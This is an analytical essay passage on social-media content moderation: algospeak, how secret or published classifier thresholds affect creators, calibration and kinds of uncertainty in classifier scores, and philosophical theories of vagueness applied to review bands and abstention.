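People in this model know exactly what the classifier accepts, whereas most people on social media have to guess. Many use algospeak, which is substitute wording for topics they expect a platform to suppress, such as "seggs" for "sex". PBS reports that TikTok publishes no official list of banned words, so creators share theories about what it suppresses and sometimes censor themselves needlessly.

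The linguist Kendra Calhoun describes her research on TikTok in the University of Illinois' *How do people use self-censorship to avoid having their content suppressed* (2024). People from all backgrounds changed their wording to avoid suppression, but those who feared it most were mainly from marginalized groups. Many of her examples came from Black, transgender or queer creators. TikTok publishes no statistics that would show whether it suppresses these creators more often than others.

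The largest count comes from *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation* (Zhao, 2026), which covers the Chinese captions of 200,913 film-summary videos from 96 YouTube channels. Most of these channels also post on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. About 80% of the channels and 15% of the videos contained altered words. Creators altered words about killing most often, 5.5% of the time, compared with 3.5% for words about weapons and 2.7% for words about sex.

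These figures are a lower bound for the videos studied, because Zhao counted only one kind of alteration. They may be higher than the figures for other videos, because Zhao chose film summaries partly for having a lot of violence and sex. The captions contained almost no altered versions of the most politically sensitive terms, such as the name of China's leader. Zhao suspects that creators avoid those subjects altogether, and a count of altered words can't measure such self-censorship.

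### How often the fear is justified

Nobody has published a reliable rate of suppression by platforms. Zhao checked indirectly by restoring the original words in a sample of captions and running them through two commercial tools that warn creators about risky wording. Of the 171 words that creators had altered, at least one tool flagged 61, or 36%. The tools also flagged thousands of words that creators had left alone. Because the tools are based on guesses about what platforms do, the result measures how far creators and tool makers agree on which words are risky, not how much platforms suppress.

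Creators also altered thousands of superlatives, such as "first" and "most". Chinese law bans absolute claims in advertising, and Douyin enforces the ban on merchants. A Douyin vice-president has said the restriction does not apply to ordinary users, and the company calls many supposed bans rumours. If that is true, creators who summarize films have been following a rule that applies only to merchants. They kept altering words despite the company's assurances, which Zhao attributes to a lack of trust.

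In January 2026, after American investors took control of TikTok's US business, users said the app was suppressing posts about President Trump, immigration raids and the shooting of a protester. Good Authority's *Was there censorship on TikTok after the U.S. takeover?* (2026) tracked posts by keyword. Posts on these subjects fell almost to zero on January 25, but so did posts containing "recipe" or "oscar", and posting recovered about a day later. This pattern fits the server outage that TikTok reported. The researchers could not rule out small-scale suppression, and they had no access to private messages, where users said TikTok was blocking the word "Epstein".

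Other fears have been well founded. The Fuller Project reports that Instagram removed The Vulva Gallery, an educational account that its creator had built up over nine years. Britain's National Health Service had used her drawings. Thomas (2025), writing for the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, cites a survey of 159 organizations, businesses and creators working on sexual and reproductive health. Meta's platforms had removed content from 63% of them. That figure includes anyone who had ever lost a post, so it doesn't measure how likely a typical post is to be removed. Some of the removals may have been correct, and people who have lost posts may be more willing to answer such a survey.

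A creator's fear can be reasonable even if the platform would have allowed most of the words she alters. If altering a word takes little effort and losing her account would erase years of work, even a small risk of losing it makes the change worthwhile. People in Hardt's model make the same calculation, except that they know the threshold and she has to guess it.

### What substitute words cost speakers

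Altering a word can cause problems that are easy to overlook. For *It feels incongruent to talk about reducing shame*, Pinch, Suenzo and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 sex education professionals who post on social media. One wants to reduce shame about sex but feels she undermines that message each time she misspells the word. Another spent two or three months replying to every comment that said she couldn't spell "sex" or was ashamed to say it. Viewers who took the misspelling for ignorance may also have trusted her advice less.

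Substitutes are also harder to understand. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) tested language models and found that the more people altered a word, the less often the models detected the topic and the less well they understood the term. People may understand altered words better or worse than the models did. A teenager searching for medical advice in plain words may miss a video whose captions use substitutes, and an investigator may miss footage of a killing in a war for the same reason.

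### Effects on the review band

A substitute word is a useful warning sign only while most of the people using it are breaking the rules. Suppose people publish 10,000 posts about sex, of which 500 break a platform's rules. At first, 300 of the violating posts and 95 of the permitted ones contain a substitute, so a post that contains it is 76% likely to be a violation. If sex educators and others start using the substitute because they fear suppression, and it appears in 2,850 of the 9,500 permitted posts, that probability falls to 9.5%.

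With the costs used before, the review band runs from 0.10 to 0.75, so a platform with no other information should remove posts containing the substitute in the first situation and allow them without review in the second. A classifier trained on the first situation would still remove them in the second, including 2,850 that break no rule.

Reviewers who don't know a substitute also have to look at the thread, the rest of the video or the account's other posts to find out what it means. Fewer posts are then worth reviewing, because the extra time makes each review more expensive and reviewers who guess instead will make more mistakes.

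A platform may eventually enforce its rule against the substitute word too. Daniel Klug, who co-wrote one of the first academic studies of algospeak, says in *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media* that TikTok soon learns new spellings and people move on to others. Douyin claims it can moderate sensitive words even when people alter them. An educator can therefore lose a post over a word that appears in no published rule and that she chose only because she was afraid to use the ordinary one. This is likely to confirm her fear, and her next substitute will be one that neither the classifier nor the reviewers have seen.

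### Publishing thresholds or keeping them secret

Platforms have a good reason to keep thresholds secret. In the bunching example, authors stop just below 0.30 because they know the threshold. If they knew only that it was between 0.20 and 0.40, they would have to edit more to be safe, and some would decide it wasn't worth the effort. However, the uncertainty also makes authors of harmless posts edit more than they need to.

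Hardt and colleagues doubt that a classifier can stay secret, because information leaks and outsiders can often learn about it from its decisions. They hope that classifiers designed to withstand gaming can work even when public, though they accept that secrecy may sometimes be necessary. Secrecy also protects a platform least against the people it most wants to stop, because a spammer with thousands of posts sees far more decisions than a teacher who posts once a week.

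Zhao argues that greater transparency would reduce needless alterations. The substitute-word example suggests that this would also help the platform, because if educators went back to ordinary words, the substitute would again be a good sign of evasion. Zhao's data also offer slight evidence that creators respond to explicit rules. In videos with embedded advertisements, creators altered superlatives more often than in other videos posted on the same days (3.0% against 2.2%), as expected from the advertising law, but altered words about the police less often (1.3% against 3.3%). But only 498 videos had such advertisements, and Zhao could not explain why creators altered words on the other topics less often.

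A published threshold would not give honest users much of this benefit, because someone who knows the line is at 0.30 still doesn't know what her post scores. Showing users their scores as well would let evaders check each edit. Honest users would gain more from examples of permitted wording and from a notice, with reasons, whenever the platform restricts one of their posts. People who adapt to a clearly explained rule will often do what the platform wants, such as cutting the most graphic seconds of a video, while people who adapt to a score may change only what the classifier detects.

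The numbers themselves are more useful to outside researchers, who could check how many posts fall between two thresholds and how often the decisions on either side are wrong. The researchers who investigated TikTok want platforms to let outsiders study their recommendation systems. They warn that without good evidence, false accusations could make real suppression more tempting, since a company that expects accusations anyway has less to lose. Giving auditors confidential access would allow such checks without revealing the thresholds to every user, but users would then have to trust the auditors.

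## Telling an unsure classifier from an ambiguous request and a vague rule

A platform cannot tell from a score of 0.55 whether the classifier is unsure, the post has two readings or the rule is vague. It can narrow down the cause by checking what its classifier learned to predict and by testing for each possibility separately.

### What a score predicts

To check whether scores are calibrated, someone has to know which posts break the rule. In practice, platforms compare scores with people's labels. A classifier may therefore predict the correct application of the rule, the next reviewer's label or the majority label. Suppose 100 reviewers judge three posts. A perfect predictor of each target would give these scores:

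| Post | Reviewers who say "violation" | Correct application | Next reviewer's label | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pomegranates | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Realistic horror-film make-up | 70 | 0 | 0.70 | 1 |
| Boxer's swollen face | 55 | unclear | 0.55 | 1 |

If the review band runs from 0.10 to 0.75, a perfect predictor of the next reviewer's label sends the make-up and boxer posts to review. A perfect predictor of the majority label removes both automatically and sends nothing to review unless reviewers tie. So disputed posts stay in the band however good the classifier becomes if it predicts individual labels, but if it predicts majority labels, the band can contain only posts it has not yet learned to predict.

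With small panels, the difference nearly disappears. If the platform picks five of the 100 reviewers at random, a majority of them will call the boxer's photograph a violation about 59% of the time, so a perfect predictor of that panel's majority gives 0.59.

Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* that ordinary calibration tests can hide disagreement. These tests count the majority label as correct, so a model that predicts that label with 100% confidence has no calibration error, even if 40% of annotators reject it.

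A classifier can be better calibrated against majority labels but worse at predicting how annotators split. Inoshita and Ueno (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP*, trained classifiers on Reddit comments that annotators had sorted into 28 emotions. Measured against majority labels, a plain classifier had a calibration error of 0.061, compared with 0.193 for their own method. But their method's probabilities were closer to the way annotators had split, so a platform that chose the better-calibrated classifier would have learned less about disagreement.

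### Vague rules and unsure classifiers

A rule can be clear about one post and vague about another, and a classifier can be sure or unsure in either case.

| | Unsure classifier | Confident classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Rule clear about the post | Pomegranates (0.55) | Beheading (0.98) |
| Rule vague about the post | Boxer's swollen face (0.34) | Video of a cut that divides reviewers six to four (0.90) |

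The left-hand column is the review band. It includes the pomegranates but not the cut, which the platform removes automatically. The message about Dan belongs in the top row once someone has read the thread, because the rule is clear on either reading. Without the thread, a classifier might be unsure about the message or confidently pick the wrong reading.

Clear cases can outnumber vague ones in the review band even if the classifier is unsure about vague posts much more often. Suppose the rule is vague about 500 of 10,000 posts, and the classifier is unsure about 60% of those and 10% of the rest. The band then holds 300 vague posts and 950 clear ones, so only 24% of its posts are vague, and the other 200 vague posts never enter it. If a better classifier is unsure about only 2% of the clear posts, the vague share rises to 61%, but the same 200 vague posts still don't enter the band.

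### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Machine learning researchers divide uncertainty into two kinds. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what a model has learned, so more data or a better model can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome, as when someone throws a fair die, and further learning can't remove it.

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, define the two so that they add up to a total. To apply their definition to moderation, let s be the share of reviewers who would say "violation" and p the classifier's score. The total uncertainty, in bits, is

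−s log<sub>2</sub> p − (1 − s) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − p).

The aleatoric part is the formula's minimum value, which occurs when p equals s. The epistemic part is the rest.

| Post | s | p | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxer's swollen face | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.993 | 0.133 | 1.126 |
| Pomegranates | 0 | 0.55 | 0 | 1.152 | 1.152 |

The totals are almost the same, but nearly all of the boxer's uncertainty is aleatoric and all of the pomegranates' is epistemic. The platform doesn't know s, so it can't work out this split from the score. Tomov and colleagues prove that no function of a model's predicted probabilities can reliably separate the two parts. A score of 0.5, for example, has no epistemic uncertainty if reviewers split evenly and one bit of it if they all agree.

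Comparing several models doesn't solve the problem either. Disagreement between models, which researchers often treat as a sign of epistemic uncertainty, can occur even when their average is exactly right. For example, if one model gives the boxer's photograph a probability of 1 of being a violation, another gives it 0, and reviewers split evenly, the models' average of 0.5 matches the reviewers' split.

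Both kinds of uncertainty differ from vagueness. Although "six" has a clear meaning, the next throw of a die is uncertain. Careless reviewers can make the next label just as hard to predict when the rule is clear. Conversely, if an office convention leads every reviewer to allow facial injuries, the aleatoric uncertainty about the boxer falls to zero, even though the published rule is as vague as before.

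In some models of moderation, missing context also counts as aleatoric uncertainty. Lykouris and Weng use the term for information that a reviewer can see but a classifier could not predict from a post's features, even with unlimited data. This definition fits the message about Dan, which the thread would clarify, but not the boxer's photograph, because a reviewer may have all the facts and still be unable to say whether the rule covers it.

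Epistemic uncertainty differs from vagueness because a classifier could learn exactly how reviewers label swollen faces even if the rule doesn't settle whether swollen faces are graphic.

### Uncertainty measures on ambiguous questions

Language models offer more evidence than a single score. Researchers can sample several answers and check whether they agree, examine the model's internal activations, or ask the model how sure it is.

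Tomov and colleagues tested measures of this kind on six open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. They calculated how often each measure correctly ranked two questions by epistemic uncertainty, so 0.5 is chance. The results ranged from 0.65 to 0.91 on trivia questions with one right answer, and from 0.49 to 0.67 on two sets of questions that mostly had several right answers.

One of those questions asks for the name of one princess in *Frozen*. The researchers estimated the correct probabilities by counting mentions in Wikipedia. They found 188 for Elsa and 91 for Anna, so an ideal model would answer "Elsa" 67% of the time. By this standard, a model that always answers "Elsa" has a large epistemic error, even though it is never wrong. The question is clear, so the result is more relevant to posts that divide reviewers than to messages that can be read two ways.

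To test unclear questions separately, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, made three versions of each of 539 questions: one with a single right answer, one with several, and one missing a detail that the model needed. They tried 16 uncertainty measures on five models, including GPT-4.1, and scored each measure from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (a perfect ranking of good and bad answers). The best measure scored 0.64 on the clear single-answer questions, but none scored above 0.45 once the researchers mixed in the questions with a missing detail.

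The two changes distorted the measures in opposite directions. If a question has ten equally good answers, each may get only a tenth of the probability, so a model that could give any of them looks unsure. When a detail was missing, the models almost never asked for it. They chose one reading and answered, and their measured uncertainty was lower than when they got clear questions wrong. A guard model might similarly classify the message about Dan as chess talk and score it 0.03, and then nobody would check the thread.

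The study tested five models, none of them reasoning models, and results varied between them. For two of the five, the best measure on the mix that included unclear questions was asking the model how sure it was.

A separate check for ambiguity may help. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that adding an ambiguity signal improved predictions of models' errors across all the models and data sets tested. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026) describes ShaQ, a method that traces uncertainty to particular phrases in a question and that consistently gave ambiguous questions higher uncertainty than clear ones. Such a tool might single out "slaughtered" in the message about Dan, and the platform could then fetch the thread. But these experiments tested ambiguous wording, so they are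 weak evidence that any measure would detect a vague rule.

### Predicting how reviewers will split

A platform can also train or prompt a model to predict the share of reviewers who would choose each label. Ni and colleagues tested this on hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot answers, using language models with 8 billion to 671 billion parameters. Asking a model for these shares nearly always predicted disagreement better than asking it ten times for the most likely label and counting the answers. Counting usually predicted the majority label better.

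On a random sample of hate-speech data, the best prompted model's predictions of disagreement correlated with actual disagreement at 0.46. A much smaller model trained on thousands of human labels reached 0.55. Both could help rank posts for an expert panel, but they would miss many disputed ones.

Models trained to reason on problems with checkable answers did worse than ordinary chat models on the items with the most disagreement. Ni and colleagues read a small sample of outputs and found that the reasoning models usually assumed everyone would apply the guidelines in the same way. That assumption is reasonable in the pomegranate example but wrong in the boxer example.

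In *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026) found that two models rating the severity of bullying in Instagram comments could have similar accuracy on majority labels but differ greatly in how well they matched the split among annotators. Adjusting a model's probabilities after training achieved most of the improvement from retraining it on the full split. The adjustment takes little compute, but like Hu's correction for overconfidence, it can't separate two posts that the model scores identically.

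Inoshita and Ueno's method could identify which emotions annotators disputed, with a correlation of about 0.49, but the data covered only 23 emotions and the confidence interval ran from 0.10 to 0.78. The study also compared whole categories, not individual comments, so a platform might be able to use a similar measure to decide which rules to rewrite but not which posts to review.

### A test for each source

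To test for classifier uncertainty, the platform can collect more labelled examples of similar posts, retrain the classifier and see whether the score moves. After a few hundred videos of fruit, the pomegranates' score should fall from 0.55 towards 0. However, if the new examples carry only majority labels, the boxer's score will also move towards 0 or 1, and the platform may wrongly conclude that his photograph was a clear case. With individual labels, his score should settle near 0.55. A score that stays in the middle doesn't prove that the rule is vague, since the classifier may be too small to learn the difference or may lack necessary information.

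Reviewers can test for request ambiguity by getting more context and seeing whether they converge on one label. This fails when no context exists or the user lies about what he meant. Context can also raise new questions. If the boxer's caption says he wants to warn people about head injuries, reviewers may have to decide whether the post counts as raising awareness. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that human coders disagreed more about longer texts, although it compared different texts rather than the same text with and without context.

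Testing whether a rule is vague requires several experts who know the rule, have all the relevant facts and decide independently. If they still disagree, the rule may be vague. The platform should run this test after adding context and include posts from outside the review band, because the video of the cut falls there.

Experts can also disagree because one of them was careless. Ni and colleagues reduced this problem in their set of disputed items by requiring at least two annotators to disagree with the majority. If five reviewers each mislabel a random 5% of clear posts, about 23% of those posts will get at least one wrong label, but only about 2% will get two or more. Asking the dissenters for their reasons would catch some of the remaining errors.

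The Instagram comments come close to such a test. Five annotators rated each comment, with access to the surrounding thread and a rubric with examples. Among 9,553 comments that most annotators considered bullying and that had a single most common severity rating, all five agreed on the severity of only 4.1%. Agreement on severity was 0.19 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

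Bisharat and colleagues conclude that the annotators disagreed because the task is subjective. They reason that vague instructions could not be the cause, since the annotators had a rubric. But even a careful rubric can leave cases between "mild" and "moderate", which are vague words. The annotators were also paid crowd workers, not experts, so carelessness or misunderstanding may explain part of the disagreement.

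Agreement can also mislead, because experts with the same training may all allow the boxer's photograph even though the published rule does not settle the case. Experts who know only the published wording would be a better test of it.

### Disagreement about the standard and its application

Experts may also disagree because they have different values. Stewart (2021), in *Detecting Fake News*, separates disagreement about what a platform should moderate from disagreement about whether an item falls into that category. In one of her examples, Facebook's fact-checkers put a "false" label on an article that criticized climate models, and Facebook then removed the label because the article was an opinion piece. People could agree that the article's claims were false and still disagree about whether fact-checkers should assess opinion pieces.

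A platform can partly separate these disagreements by asking each expert whether the rule covers the post and whether it should. If they all agree that the rule allows the boxer's photograph but some think it should be banned, they disagree about what the rule should be. Disagreement caused by a vague rule appears in their answers to the first question.

Stewart argues that values can also affect the first question. When the presidential candidate Beto O'Rourke proposed ending tax exemptions for religious institutions that opposed same-sex marriage, one headline described the plan as a way to "oppress" churches. Readers could know every detail of the proposal and still disagree about whether that word fits, because it both describes an action and condemns it.

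This kind of dispute need not involve a borderline case. One reader may think the plan is clearly oppressive and another that it clearly isn't. A more precise definition of "oppress" would favour one side's values, whereas a line about facial injuries might satisfy reviewers who were merely unsure about the boxer. The same problem can affect rules against "hateful" or "degrading" posts. Hesitation among experts suggests vagueness, and firm but opposite answers suggest a conflict of values, though some people answer firmly even when a case is unclear.

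When a diverse group of moderators can't agree on an item, Stewart suggests adding a "content is disputed" label that explains why they disagreed. She limits her argument to news and other factual claims, where the explanation could help readers judge an article. A similar label on the boxer's photograph would be accurate, but it wouldn't help someone who did not want to see the injury unless it covered the picture.

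## What theories of vagueness imply for an abstention band

Chow's rule compares the loss from a wrong answer with the loss from giving none, so it assumes that every case has a right answer. There is a right answer about which numeral a smudge on a cheque was meant to be, but there may be none about whether the boxer's photograph is graphic. Philosophers disagree about whether "this picture is graphic" is either true or false in such a case, and their theories differ on what the probability p in Chow's rule stands for and what a review can achieve.

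### A hidden line

Epistemicism is the view that vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can find. On this view, there is an exact number of grains at which a collection becomes a heap and, presumably, an exact depth at which a cut becomes graphic. Timothy Williamson published a prominent defence of epistemicism in 1994.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an argument that vague terms have sharp boundaries. A one-day-old human is a child, and someone who is a child on one day seems to still be a child on the next. But repeating that step 36,499 times implies that a 100-year-old is a child, so the step must fail somewhere. In classical logic, it follows that childhood has a last day. Epistemicists accept this conclusion, while many other philosophers would rather change the logic.

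If there is a hidden line, p is simply the probability that a cut is deep enough to reach it. Suppose a platform is sure that a 5-millimetre cut is not graphic and thinks the line is equally likely to be at any whole number of millimetres from 6 to 15. A 10-millimetre cut is graphic if the line is at 10 or below, so its p is 0.5. With the costs used before, the band between 0.10 and 0.75 contains cuts of 7 to 12 millimetres.

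However, the reviewer doesn't know where the line is either. If she is as uncertain as the platform, her best option is to remove a 10-millimetre cut, at an expected cost of 2. The software would have made the same decision without the cost of a review. Epistemicism therefore allows Chow's formula to apply to absolute borderline cases but removes the usual reason for reviewing them, that the reviewer can find the right answer. On this view, the platform also can't check its calibration, because it has people's labels but doesn't know where the line is.

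Williamson holds that when usage is evenly balanced, a statement is false because usage does not make it true. If usage of "graphic" were balanced over the boxer's photograph, the photograph would not be graphic and the rule would allow it. But if the rule permitted only "mild" pictures and usage of "mild" were balanced too, the photograph would not be mild and the platform should remove it. The verdict could then depend on which of the two words the policy team chose.

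### Whether data on usage could find the line

Kerr and Scharp (2022), in *The End of Vagueness*, argue that people could learn more about such boundaries than Williamson thought. They start from the business model of companies such as Google and Facebook, which collect enormous amounts of data about what people say and do and use it to sell advertising. Williamson held that everyone's use of a word determines its meaning, but he gave four reasons why nobody could work out the line from usage. Kerr and Scharp answer each of them:

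1. Nobody can survey all the uses of a word. They reply that companies now collect data on usage at a scale that Williamson could not have taken into account in 1994.
2. Usage could easily have been slightly different, which would have moved the line. Anyone who placed it correctly would be right by luck, and a lucky guess isn't knowledge. They reply that small differences in usage don't change meanings. Linguists test theories of meaning mostly against speakers' judgments about which sentences follow from, contradict or mean the same as others, and those judgments are much more stable.
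3. Nobody knows how usage determines meaning, and the line need not be where the majority changes its mind. They reply that linguists' theories, together with the evidence for them, already describe how meaning depends on usage.
4. Usage includes mistakes, as when people judge someone thinner than he is. They reply that these mistakes don't matter. People who mistake some windows for doors still accept that if Heather broke the window, the window broke.

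The last three replies depend on the claim that a fairly narrow set of judgments fixes meaning, which is the weak point of the argument. Two reviewers can agree about everything that follows from "this picture is graphic" and still draw the line in different places. Kerr and Scharp consider a similar objection and answer that linguists' theories do assign each word a definite set of things it applies to. But a theory can assign such a set without evidence that the set is the right one.

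In their example of progress, experts know a plant's chemistry and genetics but can't classify it until an algorithm trained on expert classifications identifies it as an orchid. Kerr and Scharp conclude that "orchid" has become less vague. A classifier trained on reviewers' labels could likewise classify the boxer. But botanists can use their shared theory to show that an expert's label is wrong, whereas the classifier learns what reviewers tend to say, which by Williamson's third reason is not the same as finding the line.

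Kerr and Scharp reject Williamson's claim that the ignorance is permanent, but even they don't expect data to settle every case. They think it most plausible that only some vagueness is ignorance, and that in other cases usage leaves the question open or the world itself is indeterminate. On that view, a platform with perfect data on usage could settle some pictures like the boxer's but not others.

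### When there is no fact to be wrong about

Other philosophers deny that a hidden fact exists. *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* gives the hypothetical example of a community with a term for one of the two square roots of −1. What its members usually say is true whichever root the term refers to, so there seems to be no fact about which one it is. More recordings of their speech would presumably not settle the question.

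Supervaluationists count a vague statement as true if it is true on every acceptable way of making its words precise. "The boxer's photograph is graphic or it isn't" passes this test, but neither half passes on its own, so "the photograph is graphic" is neither true nor false.

If the boxer's photograph neither breaks the content rule nor complies with it, leaving it up isn't a missed violation and removing it isn't a false block. Chow's rule then can't be applied, because it decides when to abstain by weighing the losses from those two errors.

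Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, uses a thought experiment to show how indeterminacy complicates decisions. Alpha, who cares only about himself, is about to enter a machine called the Cabinet. Someone called Omega will come out, and it will be indeterminate whether Omega is Alpha. Alpha can invest money now to make Omega rich. Investing is worth 100 to Alpha if he is Omega and −100 if he isn't. Keeping the money is worth 10 if he is Omega and −90 if he isn't. If the machine gave him an ordinary 50% chance of survival, investing would have an expected value of 0 and keeping the money −40, so he should invest. When survival is indeterminate, he has the same four values but no probabilities to weight them by.

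Alpha could invest whenever Omega's prize is above some fixed amount. Williams argues that such a threshold makes sense in this case if Alpha is an epistemicist or thinks that truth comes in degrees, but not if he keeps classical logic and denies that there is a hidden fact. A platform that applies cost thresholds to every post behaves the same way, so in effect it treats borderline cases as one of the first two views would.

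Degrees of truth let the platform scale the loss from each decision to how graphic a photograph is. If the boxer's photograph is graphic to degree 0.55, allowing it might bring a loss of 5.5 and removing it a loss of 1.8. These losses are the same whoever decides, so even a reviewer who knew the exact degree could do no better than 1.8. A review would add its own cost without reducing the loss.

Williams instead proposes that someone who has to act can resolve the indeterminacy arbitrarily, but that the choice then constrains later ones. He thinks this model, which resembles precedent, handles indeterminacy in law well. Reviewers could decide the first photograph of a swollen face either way, as long as they treated later ones the same way. This is a reason to record decisions but not to pay reviewers, since software could also make an arbitrary choice. *Time-Slice Epistemology and Action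 Under Indeterminacy* objects to Williams's theory and denies that rationality includes any requirement that is essentially about consistency over time. Fairness to users would still give a platform a separate reason to be consistent.

### Partial belief that doesn't multiply

The philosopher Stephen Schiffer argues that half-believing a borderline statement differs from being unsure about an ordinary fact. Wright (2006), in *Vagueness-related Partial Belief and the Constitution of Borderline Cases*, explains the difference with Schiffer's example of Tom Cruise losing his hair one strand at a time while putting on weight.

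At some point Cruise is borderline bald and borderline fat. An onlooker who can't weigh him or count his hairs might be 60% confident that he weighs more than 220 pounds and 60% confident that he has fewer than 7,000 hairs. If the two are independent, she should be only 36% confident that both are true, because each adds a chance of being wrong. But if she is inclined to degree 0.6 to call him fat and equally inclined to call him bald, it seems reasonable for her to be inclined to degree 0.6 to call him both. Schiffer's rule for such beliefs gives a conjunction the lower of its two parts' values instead of their product.

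If Schiffer is right, this is evidence against epistemicism. An epistemicist thinks that each of the four statements about Cruise is either true or false, though we don't know which, so the onlooker's confidence should multiply in both cases.

The difference could change a platform's decisions. Suppose a rule bans videos that are both "graphic" and "gratuitous", and a video scores 0.6 on each. Multiplying gives 0.36, while Schiffer's rule gives 0.6. When a review costs 2, the review band runs from 0.20 to 0.50, so the platform would send the video to a reviewer if it multiplied and remove it if it used Schiffer's rule.

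MacFarlane, in *The Things We (Sorta Kinda) Believe*, finds the basic idea compelling but shows that the rules give strange results. Tek is taller than Tim, and both are borderline tall. Someone believes to degree 0.5 that Tek is tall, and so also to degree 0.5 that he is not, and believes to degree 0.4 that Tim is tall. Belief in a conjunction takes the lower of the two values, so "Tim and Tek are both tall" gets 0.4. "Tim is tall and Tek is not" also gets 0.4, even though Tek is the taller man. A moderation system built on this rule would give equal support to removing two cuts and to removing only the shallower one.

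Vagueness and ignorance often occur together. A classifier may be unable to measure the depth of a cut accurately in a dark video, and the depth may be borderline anyway. Schiffer gives each statement two values, one for ordinary uncertainty and one for vagueness, and requires the four values for a statement and its negation to add up to 1. MacFarlane describes a case in which someone is unsure how many hairs Frank has and how tall Mary is, and some of the possibilities are borderline. The four values for "Frank is bald and Mary is tall" and its negation then add up to 0.97 instead of 1. This is a serious problem for using the theory in a review band, where mixed cases are common.

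Schiffer also hoped to define borderline cases by this state of mind. Wright objects that a person could get into the same state for unrelated reasons, such as a neurological disorder that affected their beliefs about tomorrow's snow. If Schiffer answers that the state must come from the concept itself, then the concept's vagueness explains the state rather than the reverse. Wright accepts that the objection doesn't refute every theory of this kind. A similar objection applies to classifiers, since the pomegranate video's middling score doesn't make it a borderline case.

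### Rough sets and three-way decisions

Zdzisław Pawlak, a Polish computer scientist, introduced rough sets in 1982. In his approach, vagueness comes from the limits of a description. Suppose a platform has labelled 100 posts but describes each one only by whether it shows red liquid and what kind of injury it shows. The platform can't tell apart posts with the same description, so it has to treat them as a block.

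| Description | Posts | Labelled violations | Pawlak's region | Decision with costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No red liquid, no injury | 40 | 0 | outside | allow |
| Red liquid, no injury | 20 | 3 | boundary | review |
| Shallow wound | 20 | 11 | boundary | review |
| Deep wound | 10 | 9 | boundary | block |
| Severed limb | 10 | 10 | inside | block |

Blocks that contain only violations are inside the set, and blocks that contain none are outside it. The mixed blocks form the boundary region, which here contains 50 posts. One harmless post among a thousand posts of deep wounds would put the whole block in the boundary region.

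Yiyu Yao's three-way decisions relax this by assigning a loss to accepting, rejecting or deferring each kind of case. With the usual losses for errors and reviews, the limits are the same as in Chow's rule, 0.10 and 0.75. Posts showing deep wounds, 90% of which are violations, are no longer in the boundary, and 40 posts remain there. If the loss for a review is 2, the limits become 0.20 and 0.50. The platform then allows the posts with red liquid and no injury and blocks those with shallow wounds, which empties the boundary without changing the meaning of "graphic".

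Pawlak's original region doesn't depend on costs, so it is a better candidate for a model of vagueness. But it does depend on which features are used to describe the posts. Adding "fruit" to the list of features would move the pomegranates out of the boundary. If the features were detailed enough to give every post its own block, with one label each, the boundary would disappear, but the boxer's photograph would be as hard to classify as before. A precise rule can also have a boundary region. If a rule bans posts made before noon and the platform records only the date, nearly every block will be mixed.

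A defender could use every reviewer's label instead of one label per post. A photograph would then stay in the boundary if two reviewers disagreed about it, however detailed its description became. This is an improvement, but it identifies disagreement, which can come from carelessness as well as vagueness.

A more general difficulty is that "borderline" has borderline cases of its own, just as it is unclear exactly when twilight begins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a buffer zone between true and false therefore only moves the sharp line, since a new one has to separate the true cases from the intermediate ones. This is no objection to Yao's method as a way of making decisions, because a platform needs exact limits to act. But as accounts of vagueness, rough sets and three-way decisions replace the ordinary notion with one that is easier to work with and is closest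 to relative borderline cases.

### Abstention and suspended judgment

Philosophers say that someone suspends judgment when they neither believe nor disbelieve an answer to a question they are considering. Schuster asks how closely a machine's abstention resembles this, starting with why people suspend judgment. They may do so because of a feature of the case itself, such as a cup's color being on the border between blue and green. More often, they lack enough evidence for any answer.

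In her comparison, a classifier that abstains because two labels look likely is like the people who lack evidence, since it has some support for each label but not enough for either. Vagueness, by contrast, is a positive reason to suspend judgment. A classifier and a person may therefore both abstain on the boxer's photograph, but for different reasons.

Schuster then compares two ways of building abstention into a system. In attached abstention, a separate part decides whether to abstain, either before the classifier runs or after it produces an answer. The ordinary two-threshold band works this way. In merged abstention, the classifier learns "abstain" as one of its outputs during training. Designers can label some examples "abstain" by hand, or they can keep the existing labels and assign abstaining a smaller loss than an error, such as 0.2 instead of 1.

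She prefers merged systems for three reasons. First, suspended judgment is a response to the question itself. An attached system has already chosen "graphic" or "not graphic" when it abstains, so it is responding to the separate question of whether that answer is certain enough. Second, merged systems learn when to abstain, whereas programmers usually hard-code the rule in attached ones. Third, a merged system can explain an abstention by pointing to features of the input, while an attached one can report little more than that its confidence was below the threshold.

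Her evidence for the third reason is an experiment by Thulasidasan and colleagues. They gave 10% of their training images random labels and marked those images with a smudge. The system learned to abstain on smudged images, and a heat map showed that the smudge was the reason. When they instead randomized the labels of all the monkey pictures, the system abstained because of monkey features. These explanations are useful, but the monkey pictures in that experiment were not borderline cases. The system had learned where labels were unreliable, and on a platform, unreliable labels could come from a vague rule or from badly trained reviewers.

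Hand-labelled abstention comes closer to what a platform would need to mark vagueness. Schuster compares it to suspending judgment because a question has no definite answer, and the version with a small loss to suspending judgment because one's evidence is too weak. She warns that hand-labelling is slow and that people often can't tell which cases a machine will find hard. The second problem matters less for vagueness, since people can say when a rule leaves a picture unsettled, but the labels would have to come from those judgments. Qwen3Guard's "controversial" labels come from conflicts between a strict model and a loose one, so a case can get that label without any person having considered it borderline.

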